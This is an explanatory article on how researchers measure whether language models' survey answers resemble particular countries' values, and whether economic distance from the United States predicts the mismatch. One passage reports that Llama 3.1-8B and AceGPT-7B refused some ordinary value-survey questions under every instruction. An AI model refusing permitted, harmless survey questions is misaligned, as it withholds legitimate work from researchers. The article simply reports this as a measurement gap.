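# Economic distance from the United States as a predictor of cultural bias in language models

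## What does it mean for a language model to be culturally close to a country?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, then tuned by its developer to answer questions. For some years researchers have given these models questions from international surveys of people's values. The models' answers are usually closest to those of people in wealthy Western countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) found that five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

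Those populations have unusual values by world standards, and they are also rich. So the resemblance may reflect a cultural leaning, income, or who writes the text that models learn from. Economic distance from the United States (roughly, how many times richer or poorer than the US a country is) is one possible predictor of how badly a model will match a country. Testing it requires measuring how close a model's answers are to those of a country's people. Researchers have several ways to do this, which do not always give the same result.

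### One question, two countries and a model

The World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, asks people whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something they don't mind. Suppose researchers ask people in two countries this question, ask a model the same question a hundred times, and get the following answers. The numbers are invented.

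| | Good | Don't mind | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Country B | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Model | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Most readers would call the model closer to Country A, where the typical person doesn't mind either way, than to Country B, where the typical person wants the opposite of what the model favours. But a measure that counts only how many of the model's answers would have to change puts the two countries at the same distance, because 40 in every 100 would have to change to match either one. The result depends on whether the measure takes into account that "don't mind" lies between "good" and "bad".

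### The survey and the value map

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has run in seven waves, mostly through face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wave 7, from 2017 to 2022, had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), gives 153,716 respondents in 80 countries, probably because it includes the European Values Study, a sister survey that shares many of the questions.

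The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the survey to a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) up to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, personal autonomy and political participation. Ten indicators determine a country's position. Johnson reproduces the survey association's loadings, which measure how strongly each indicator is related to its axis, up to a maximum of 1.

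| Indicator | Axis | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Traditional to secular-rational | 0.70 |
| Obedience and faith, over independence and determination, as qualities for children | Traditional to secular-rational | 0.61 |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Traditional to secular-rational | 0.61 |
| National pride | Traditional to secular-rational | 0.60 |
| Greater respect for authority | Traditional to secular-rational | 0.51 |
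| Priority on security over self-expression and quality of life | Survival to self-expression | 0.59 |
| Happiness | Survival to self-expression | 0.59 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | Survival to self-expression | 0.58 |
| Signing a petition | Survival to self-expression | 0.54 |
| Trust in most people | Survival to self-expression | 0.44 |

Turning these answers into coordinates takes a few steps, and Tao and colleagues followed the survey association's own recipe. They pooled the two surveys for 2005 to 2022, which gave 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories. The answer scales differ, from two options for trust to ten for the importance of God, as the list in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. So they first converted every answer into standard deviations above or below the overall average. They then ran a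 principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture most of the variation between people. Each respondent ends up with two scores, PC1 and PC2, and a fixed formula stretches and shifts these to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' x and y, taken within each survey year and then across years. To place a model, Tao and colleagues put its ten answers through the same standardisation and the same weights. (The published maps themselves are hand-drawn and approximate, as the Swedish research institute IFFS notes on its page *World Values Survey*, so a picture is no substitute for the computed coordinates.)

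Comparing a model with countries is awkward because researchers score its answers as they would one respondent's, then compare the result with national averages, which lie much closer together than individuals' scores do. The two scores explain 39 percent of the variation among individuals, whereas Johnson cites 71 percent for the variation among societies; averaging over a whole country removes most of the disagreement within it. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model answer the ten items as 93,312 fictional characters, and the answers were scattered over a far wider area than countries occupy. A model can therefore fall in a part of the map where there are no countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed two small Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, above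 the top edge of their map.

The map also omits Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which Tao and colleagues dropped because at least one of the ten items had no valid answers there. Positions on the map are also related to wealth. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes populations moving from lower left to upper right as they grow more prosperous and better educated.

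### Getting an answer out of a model

A survey of a country yields a spread of answers, so researchers need a way to get a spread from a model too, rather than a single reply. At each step of writing, a model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

One method is to sample repeatedly, asking the model the same question many times with some randomness switched on and counting the replies, as in the invented example above. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question ten times.

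The other method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "good", "don't mind" and "bad", rescaled to add up to one, instead of asking it to pick an answer. Johnson used this method at Google in 2022 on LaMDA and PaLM, two early models that the company has since retired. It gives a whole distribution at once but requires access to the probabilities, which turned out to be sensitive to the answer options. The models favoured positive phrases such as "very important" whatever the question, and deleting an option that had attracted almost no probability could shift the balance among the rest. Johnson corrected for the bias towards positive phrases by replacing the model's general preference for each phrase with the corresponding human preference from the survey. On a question about religion, this roughly halved PaLM's probability for "very important". The correction may well be a sensible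 calibration, but it puts some human data into the model's score before anyone compares the model with humans.

Tao and colleagues used neither method. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model gave its most likely answer, and averaged the answers over ten wordings of the instruction (such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen"). This gives a single point on the map with no spread around it.

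A model's exact coordinates on the map deserve much less confidence than the side of the map it falls on. Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative but kept the questions the same. Mistral-7B, a small French model, moved by as much as 2.41 map units, while one of the Qwen models moved by only 0.11. Every model they could place still leaned broadly towards self-expression. Their panel of twelve includes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but consists mostly of small open models, so the largest current systems may be steadier.

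A default answer is the one a model gives when the prompt names no country. Tao and colleagues' default prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." This in a sense already assigns the model a role, so a model that answers like a Finn is portraying the average human being inaccurately. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) instead used the survey question alone as its baseline.

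A country-prompted answer is the answer a model gives when told to respond as a person from a named country. Tao and colleagues, for example, add "born in Thailand and living in Thailand" to a prompt that otherwise asks the model to respond as an average human being. Wedgwood and colleagues compared this role-play with telling the model that its user comes from the country and with asking it to predict how a person there would answer. GPT-5.4's answers initially differed from the human answers by about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mentioning the user's country reduced this gap by 0.007, role-play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073. Studies that "prompt with the country" may therefore be using methods with quite different effects.

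### Three measures of closeness

Straight-line distance on the map is the simplest measure. Suppose all ten answers together put the invented model at (1.5, 0.8), Country A at (1.2, 0.4) and Country B at (−0.9, −1.0). By Pythagoras, the model is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 units from A and √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0 units from B. Tao and colleagues report distances between default answers and countries that range from 0.2 to a little over 5. The measure is easy to picture, but it uses only ten questions and averages each country's answers. A country where everyone is lukewarm about authority therefore has the same average on that question as a country split evenly between enthusiasts and opponents.

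Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, compares the full spread of answers. It treats the percentages as piles of earth and measures how much must move, and how far, to turn one set of piles into the other. To match Country A, 40 percent of the model's answers move one step, from "bad" to "don't mind", which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. To match Country B, the same 40 percent move two steps, from "bad" to "good", which gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The usual formula gets the same result by adding the gaps between running totals. The model's running totals are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and Country B's are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 add up to 0.8. Greco and colleagues use this sum. Wedgwood and colleagues rescale it so that the largest possible distance is 1, which for three options means halving the figures to 0.2 and 0.4.

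Jensen–Shannon divergence takes no account of the order of the options. It averages the two distributions and asks how far, in bits of information, each lies from that midpoint. Write p for the model's shares, q for the country's and m for the midpoint:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The midpoint between the model and Country A is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4. The model's sum is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4), which is −0.200 + 0.351 = 0.151. The country's sum is the same, so the divergence is 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Country B, the options swap places but the numbers do not change, so the divergence is again 0.151, which gives the tie in the opening example.

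Wasserstein distance is the better choice for the question about authority because the options have an order. Some questions have unordered options, such as the one that asks people to choose among national priorities like fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. No one could say how many steps apart those priorities are. A measure that ignores order is right for questions of this type, and Wedgwood and colleagues use total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares) for them.

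### Distance in culture and distance in income

Language models resemble the populations that psychologists call WEIRD, which stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Joseph Henrich and two colleagues coined the label in 2010 for the small share of humanity on which most psychological research is based. Because the label includes wealth, it cannot help distinguish wealth from culture.

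In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) replace the WEIRD label with a numerical measure of the cultural distance between populations. They use the fixation index, a statistic from population biology, and treat survey questions as genes and answers as gene variants. The index is the share of the total variation in answers that is between two populations rather than within them. For example, if two-thirds of one country and one-third of another of equal size answer yes to a yes-or-no question, two people drawn at random from the combined population disagree 50 percent of the time, and two people from the same country disagree 44.4 percent of the time. The index is then (0.500 − 0.444) / 0.500, or 0.11. Two countries with the same distribution of answers score 0, and two countries that are each unanimous but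 give opposite answers score 1.

Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this over the questions in two waves of the World Values Survey, from 2005 to 2014. They first merged shades of the same opinion, such as "very important" and "rather important", because people in some countries favour strong wording whatever they believe. Canada's distance from the United States is 0.026, Great Britain's is 0.046, Japan's is 0.115, China's is 0.150 and Egypt's is 0.234. Norway (0.124) is further away than Zambia (0.083), so the distance is not simply a measure of income. Two countries' distances from the United States also don't show how far they are from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but they are 0.261 apart.

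Income per head is a country's gross national income or gross domestic product (GDP) divided by its population, preferably adjusted for local prices. Total GDP reflects the number of people as well as their prosperity. India, for example, has one of the largest economies in the world but a low income per head, while Luxembourg has a small economy and a high income per head. A country with a large total GDP may match a model well because many people there write, rather than because they are prosperous.

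Economic distance is the absolute difference between the logarithm of a country's income per head and that of the United States:

economic distance = |ln(income per head in the US) − ln(income per head in the country)|

A country with half the US income per person is at a distance of ln 2, or 0.69, and one with a tenth is at ln 10, or 2.30. Because the distance is logarithmic, doubling income per person from $2,000 to $4,000 shortens it as much as doubling it from $20,000 to $40,000.

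A country twice as rich as the United States would also lie at 0.69, but very few countries are richer per head. For every other country, economic distance is a constant minus log income, so a correlation with one is an equally strong correlation with the other in the opposite direction. If models match economically near countries better, that alone can hardly show whether nearness to the United States matters or wealth does. Only the few richer countries, such as Norway or Qatar, could separate the two, and Qatar is missing from Tao and colleagues' map.

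### Resemblance, imitation and rating

Studies of models and countries often conflate three questions that have different answers. One is which country's values a model's default answers resemble. The natural test is to measure the distance between the model's default answers and each country's answers.

How accurately a model imitates a named population depends on what the model knows about that population. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) calls this accuracy snapshot alignment and tests it for 40 countries on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models. A model can resemble a country closely by default and still imitate it badly. In Tao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's default answers were closest to Finland, at 0.20 from its position on the map, and were 4.10 from Jordan's. The model landed 2.43 from Finland when told to answer as an average Finn, and 0.36 from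 Jordan when told to answer as an average Jordanian.

A model can also favour a country in how it rates places, such as which of two countries it rates as safer or as having friendlier people. Residents' survey answers aren't relevant here, because the model is rating a place, not answering as a resident. A model could answer like a Norwegian by default, imitate Ghanaians well on request, and still rate Ghana poorly when someone asks where to find good schools. Income could plausibly affect any of these behaviours, through who writes the training text, how much of it describes a country, or how flattering the descriptions are. But a link between income and a model's ratings would not be evidence that its values also follow income.

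## Which countries do models' answers most resemble?

On the World Values Survey, language models' default answers are closest to those of people in rich, socially liberal countries. The closest country is the United States in one study, Finland or Sweden in another, and Germany in a third. The models' answers differ most from those of people in countries such as Jordan, Libya, Ethiopia and Pakistan. But on a different survey, which grew out of research on employees, two well-known models are closest to Iran.

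### An early comparison with 65 countries

Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?* (2023), gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. On all 262 survey variables combined, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

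They measured likeness mainly by correlation, calculating how closely each country's average human answers and the model's answers rose and fell together from question to question. Suppose a country's averages on three questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a model's are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is more extreme on two of the three questions. A high correlation therefore means that a model's answers follow a similar pattern to a country's, though the answers themselves may differ.

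Atari and colleagues then tested whether likeness fell with a country's cultural distance from the United States. They used distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues had calculated for 49 of the countries. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well the model matched different countries. The result barely changed when they used only the countries' rank order (−0.72), and it held when they allowed for neighbouring countries resembling each other. Income per head correlated even more strongly with likeness.

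The paper's abstract describes the −0.70 correlation as a result on "cognitive psychological tasks", but it was calculated from answers to the World Values Survey, which mostly asks about attitudes. The correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because the measure of cultural distance from the United States comes from earlier waves of the same survey. A model that copied the average American's answers would match other countries less closely the more their answers differed from American ones, which would produce a strong negative correlation. So the −0.70 is mostly another way of saying that the model's answers resembled those of Americans, or of a similar population such as Canadians.

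The evidence about cognition comes from a separate test, the triad task, in which people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that go together. People in Western countries are more likely than people elsewhere to choose two things in the same category, such as hair and beard, over two that are used together, such as hair and shampoo. Atari and colleagues gave the model 20 of these triads 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. Its choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human data came almost entirely from an online research platform, so they reflect whole countries less reliably than the World Values Survey's representative samples do.

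Atari and colleagues also found that the model was an outlier among human populations. When they reduced the survey variables to a smaller set of components, the model was near Western countries on the first two, which capture 34 percent of the variation, but separate from the human populations on the third and fourth. Some country has to be the nearest, however far away it is, so being closest to the United States doesn't mean that the model answered like an American in every respect.

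### Five OpenAI models on the value map

Tao and colleagues used only the ten questions behind the value map, but they covered more countries and more models. They measured the distance from GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o to each of 107 countries and territories. They averaged each model's position over ten wordings of the instruction, except for GPT-3, which they tested with only one because OpenAI withdrew it before they had added the other nine.

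The table gives the two nearest and two furthest countries for each of the four models whose distances the paper lists, along with that model's average distance to all the countries.

| Model | Nearest | Furthest | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17 | 2.69 |
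| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00 | 2.42 |

A model's position on the map determines every distance in its row. A model at the self-expression end must be far from countries at the survival end, so Jordan's place in every row adds little to what the nearest countries already show. GPT-3.5-turbo was very close to Sweden but had the largest average distance of all five models, because Sweden is near the edge of the map and a model beside it is far from most other countries.

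All five models leaned clearly towards self-expression on the horizontal axis, but they agreed much less on the vertical one. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the world average, with no trend over time. Some of these differences must be small. GPT-4o was 0.45 from Switzerland and GPT-4-turbo 0.28, so the two models can't be more than 0.73 apart.

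The United States isn't among the three nearest countries for any of the four models in the table. Johnson points out that it lies to the left of Australia and the Nordic countries on the 2022 version of the map, which means that Americans put more weight on survival values. A model that answers like a Finn or a Swede is therefore farther from the survival end of the map than the United States is. This complicates using distance from the United States as a predictor, because the models match other countries more closely.

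Atari and colleagues found the United States closest to the model, probably in part because their survey data left out the Nordic countries. They used only Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, and the Nordic countries took part in the European Values Study in those years instead. Tao and colleagues pooled the two surveys, so Finland and Sweden were available as matches. On the triad task, where Atari and colleagues did have Finnish and Swedish data, both countries were among the four closest to the model.

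### Newer models on the same map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with twelve models and 88 countries. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that year, scored 1.28 on the horizontal axis and 0.39 on the vertical axis, which puts it on the self-expression side and slightly towards secular values. GPT-4o scored 3.66 and 0.18, much further towards self-expression.

One placement of one new model isn't enough to establish that newer models have moved back towards the rest of the world. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were 3.1 units apart, more than the 2.4 that separated GPT-4o from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B just as far. Claude's answer to one of the most important questions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, differed from its original answer under 25 of 29 rewordings of the instruction.

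The average position of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was only 0.39 units from the point they took to represent Tao and colleagues' GPT results. The two maps aren't strictly interchangeable, because Nguyen and Ahmad built theirs from country averages and Tao and colleagues built theirs from individual answers. Most of the ten models are small, and they come from American, French and Chinese companies, so the lean towards self-expression isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

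The other two models have no position on the map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers tuned for Arabic, refused the question about national pride. The map therefore cannot show where models that refuse the most divisive questions would fall.

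More recent systems, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have appeared in studies of imitation rather than of default answers.

### Why Japan comes near the top

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers a wider range of large models, with ten from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers asked each model 63 questions in eleven languages between November 2024 and April 2025, collecting 332,640 answers. Each language stands for one country, such as Farsi for Iran and Portuguese for Brazil.

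The researchers had to decide what counts as a default answer. When the prompt didn't specify a perspective, models sometimes answered as a person and sometimes as a machine. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any. The researchers therefore set these answers aside and used a prompt that asked for the perspective of "a human" without naming a country.

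The comparison between models and people used 23 questions from the World Values Survey and excluded those on which countries or models hardly differed. The measure of similarity, as in Atari and colleagues' study, was the correlation across questions between a model's answers and a country's average answers. The table shows these correlations for prompts that named no country, averaged over the ten models. The middle column averages over all eleven languages, and the last uses only English, as most other studies do.

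| Country | All eleven languages | English only |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Iran | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Turkey | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Egypt | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| India | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The models' answers match four countries well and seven poorly, with a large gap between Japan and Brazil separating the two groups. The same four countries ranked highest for all ten models.

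Japan is neither Western nor English-speaking, but its place in the table may reflect how similar Japanese people's answers are to Western ones, rather than the country's wealth. On these 23 questions, their average answers correlate strongly with those of Germans, and only slightly less strongly with those of Americans and the Dutch. A model that answers like a German will therefore match Japan fairly well too, whether or not it has absorbed anything Japanese. Japan and Sweden are also equally far from the United States on Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure.

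The choice of questions probably helps Japan as well. Ten of the 23 ask whether something is justifiable, including homosexuality, abortion, suicide and casual sex. The researchers picked these ten because countries disagree about them so much. Most of the models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in nearly every setting and were fairly neutral on most other topics. A country's match with the models therefore depends heavily on how permissive its people are about sex and private life. The Egyptian survey left out the questions on homosexuality, prostitution, sex before marriage and casual sex, so Egypt's 0.14 may well overstate its match with the models.

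The choice of eleven countries limits what the result can show. The list includes no Nordic country and no English-speaking country besides the United States, so the result doesn't establish whether models' answers are closer to those of the United States or northern Europe. The four countries that match well are also the four richest per head.

### GPT-4 and Iran

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed another survey, using data on employees of a large international company. Its current version has 24 questions, many of them about work, and the answers are converted into six scores: power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (how much people value achievement and success), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation, and indulgence.

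In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave this survey to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model completed it 50 times as "an average person", at the maximum randomness setting. The researchers then compared the models with six countries by adding up the differences on the six scores. The table gives these totals, rounded to whole numbers. The smallest total in each row shows the closest country.

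| Model | US | Iran | India | France | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52 | 154 | 168 | 153 | 252 | 258 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 202 | 187 | 205 | 255 | 237 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 134 | 224 | 173 | 272 | 314 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 131 | 153 | 155 | 245 | 223 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 145 | 155 | 219 | 217 | 161 |
| Llama 3.1 | 181 | 68 | 79 | 82 | 144 | 145 |
| Mistral Large | 192 | 206 | 215 | 224 | 179 | 218 |
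| GPT-4 | 195 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 111 | 121 |

Five of the eight models give answers closest to those of the United States, including both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 are closest to Iran. Mistral Large isn't close to any of the six countries, although Japan is the nearest.

The order of the countries doesn't follow income. Averaged over the eight models, the United States is closest at 128, followed by Iran at 141, India at 159, France at 164, and Japan and China at about 210 each. India, the poorest of the six, is closer than France and Japan. Six countries are far too few to test a relationship with income, but the result shows that the pattern from the World Values Survey doesn't necessarily carry over to other questions.

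The finding about Iran is weaker than the table makes it look. Each score comes from differences between average answers on a five-point scale. The formula for individualism, for example, is:

individualism = 35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 35 × (Q9 − Q6) + constant

Here Q4 is the average answer on the importance of job security, Q1 on time for personal life, Q9 on having a job that family and friends respect, and Q6 on interesting work, on a scale from 1 (most important) to 5 (least important). A one-point change in a model's average answer to any one of these questions changes its individualism score by 35 points. Llama 3.1's distances from Iran, India and France are within 14 points of each other, so a small change in one answer could make any of the three the closest.

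Iran's published scores are also mostly near the middle of the scale. Five of the six are within 10 points of 50, and the other, long-term orientation, is 14. On the country scores that *LLMs and Cultural Values* reproduces, a respondent who scored exactly 50 on every dimension would be 70 points from India, 79 from Iran, 109 from the United States, 141 from Japan and 159 from China. Any model with middling scores will therefore tend to be close to Iran or India. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 have middling scores on most of the dimensions, so their closeness to Iran is poor evidence that they share distinctively Iranian values.

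The constant in the formula is a bigger problem, because it affects every row of the table. Researchers can set it themselves, and Luther and Brown set each one so that the middle of their own results came to 50. The constants behind the published human scores are unknown, so *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which used the same survey, rules out comparing models' absolute scores with those of countries. The choice of constants can change which country a model is closer to. With Luther and Brown's constants, GPT-5 is 87 from the United States and 202 from Iran. Without any constants, the distances would be about 275 and 260. No one knows which constants would put models and people on the same scale, and leaving them out is not a sensible way to score the survey either.

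Luther and Brown also reworded many questions so that models would answer them. For example, they asked how proud "the average person" is to be a citizen of their country, rather than how proud the respondent is. The new wording asks models to describe people in general, and that description may differ from the values a model would express if it answered for itself.

### The same model in different studies

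GPT-4 appears in three of these studies. On the value map, it was closest to Australia. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, it matched Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan better than Iran, as did the other nine models. On Hofstede's survey, it was closest to Iran and further from the United States than any of the other seven models. The instructions are unlikely to explain the contrast, because Tao and colleagues told it to answer as "an average human being" and Luther and Brown as "an average person". OpenAI may have updated the model between the studies, but differences in the questions and scoring are the more likely cause.

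The studies agree about models' answers to one survey, the World Values Survey. On its questions, models from at least seven companies, released between 2020 and 2026, lean towards the values of rich and permissive societies. This holds for straight-line distances on a cultural map based on ten questions and for correlations across dozens of questions. It also held for Atari and colleagues' 262 variables, so it doesn't depend on a handful of items about sex and religion, although those items probably strengthen it. The order of the closest countries is much less certain. It changes with the model, the questions and above all the list of countries, because a model can only be closest to a country that the researchers included.

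Rich countries that are neither Protestant nor English-speaking are the most useful for separating the effects of income and culture. Andorra and Luxembourg, both mainly Catholic, were 0.21 and 0.59 from GPT-4o on Tao and colleagues' map. This fits the idea that models' answers resemble those of wealthy countries whatever their religion, although both are small western European states with much in common with their neighbours.

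Uruguay is much poorer than the United States, yet the two tied for the closest match to the model's answers in Atari and colleagues' comparison. *LLMs and Cultural Values* mentions an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model's answers also matched those of several South American countries well, along with those of the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe. On the value map, Uruguay was about 1.57 from GPT-4o, closer than the average country, but many countries were closer. Taiwan, which is rich and East Asian, was 2.40 from GPT-4o, almost exactly the average for all 107 countries and territories.

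## How closely do wealth and values go together among people?

People in rich countries tend to be less religious than people in poor countries and to put more weight on personal freedom. A model that resembles rich countries for any reason will therefore usually resemble countries with secular, liberal values too. Exceptions include Qatar, which is rich and socially conservative, and Argentina, which is much poorer than Germany but slightly closer to the United States in its values. Telling whether models follow wealth or culture depends heavily on a small number of countries like these.

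### Modernization theory

The idea that economic development changes people's values goes back to Karl Marx, who thought that less developed countries would come to resemble industrial ones. Max Weber and, much later, Samuel Huntington thought that values endure and have an independent influence on society. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, tested both ideas on three waves of the World Values Survey, which covered 65 societies with three-quarters of the world's population. They found evidence for both. Economic development goes with a move away from absolute moral rules and towards more tolerance, trust and political participation. But a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past continues to influence a country's values even as it develops.

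Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, explain how wealth might change values. People take many of their values from the previous generation, but they also learn from their own experience. Economic growth makes them more secure, education makes them better informed, and wider contacts make them less dependent on any one group. People who worry less about survival then give higher priority to goals that used to matter less, above all the freedom to choose how to live.

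Industrialization makes a society more secular and bureaucratic, which moves it up the value map. The later growth of a knowledge economy makes people care more about autonomy and self-expression, which moves the society to the right. Together, these shifts would explain why richer countries tend to be nearer the top right.

Using surveys of 81 societies between 1981 and 2001, Inglehart and Welzel report that values in developed societies differ dramatically from those in less developed ones. There is also some evidence of change over time. In 1971, Inglehart predicted that younger generations would become more "postmaterialist", meaning they would put goals like free speech ahead of goals like stable prices. Materialists then outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six Western societies he had data for. In the foreword to Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book, the political scientist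 Hans-Dieter Klingemann reports that the two groups had since become equal in size in all six.

Countries with similar incomes can still have different values because their histories differ. Inglehart and Baker argue that development moves countries in a similar direction from different starting points. They also found that values differ much less between religious groups within a country than between countries. They think this is because schools and mass media pass on a national culture to people of every religion. A country's Catholic or Confucian heritage can therefore affect the answers of people who are neither.

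### Objections to the theory

Comparing countries at one time cannot show whether wealth changes values or values produce wealth. Trust, for example, might make a country richer by making trade easier. The rise of postmaterialism suggests that wealth came first, because the six Western societies were already prosperous in 1971 and their values changed afterwards. But education and access to information also grew in those decades, so the timing doesn't isolate the effect of income.

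Wealth and values could also have a common cause. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Schulz and three co-authors that links psychological differences between populations to the history of the Church and close-knit kinship. If such old institutions shaped both values and later prosperity, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Another objection is that part of the link between income and the value map's horizontal axis is built into the questions. The axis includes happiness and whether people put economic and physical security first, which people with little money have an obvious reason to do. A map without these two questions might show a weaker link.

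The map also leaves out many of the differences in values between countries. *Exploring the Unknown*, a paper on predicting countries' map positions before the survey reached them, reports that the two axes account for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty questions about values. The same two axes appeared when researchers repeated the analysis with 23 more countries, so they aren't an accident of the first sample.

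The persistence of cultural zones is in a sense part of the theory, which makes it harder to refute. Traditional values in a rich country can be explained by its heritage, and secular values by its wealth. Predicting a country's position in advance, as *Exploring the Unknown* attempts, is a much better test than explaining it afterwards.

### Cultural distance and income

The fixation index that Muthukrishna and colleagues use doesn't involve the two axes, and it detects differences that don't show up in averages. Brazil and Turkey, for example, score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism scale, but Brazilians disagree with each other more than Turks do. The measure uses the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries. It doesn't depend much on particular questions, since distances from the United States calculated from a random half of the questions correlate at 0.95 with those calculated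 from all of them.

Muthukrishna and colleagues correlate cultural distance from the United States with dozens of other national measures, but not with income. The closest substitute may be an index of perceived corruption, on which richer countries generally do better. Countries seen as less corrupt tend to be culturally closer to the United States, with a correlation of −0.50 across 76 countries. Income is therefore probably related to cultural distance, but the corruption figure doesn't show how strongly.

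Countries with similar incomes can be at very different cultural distances. The table compares three pairs of countries, using the International Monetary Fund's 2026 estimates of income per head, adjusted for local prices. The cultural distances come from surveys between 2005 and 2014, so the two columns describe different years.

| Country | Income per head | Cultural distance from the US |
|---|---|---|
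| Brazil | $24,400 | 0.072 |
| Egypt | $23,300 | 0.234 |
| Peru | $20,100 | 0.090 |
| Algeria | $19,700 | 0.138 |
| South Africa | $16,700 | 0.076 |
| Tunisia | $15,800 | 0.156 |

In each pair, the North African country is much further from the United States. (The index isn't linear, so a distance of 0.2 doesn't mean twice as much difference as 0.1.) The pattern is similar for China, whose five closest populations are Vietnam, South Korea, Hong Kong, Russia and Taiwan. Vietnam is far poorer than Hong Kong or Taiwan, so a shared Confucian heritage is a more likely reason than income for their closeness to China.

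A single figure for each country also hides a lot of variation within it. The average cultural distance between regions of India is 0.11, which is more than the 0.093 between India as a whole and the United States. Regions of the United States are only 0.01 apart.

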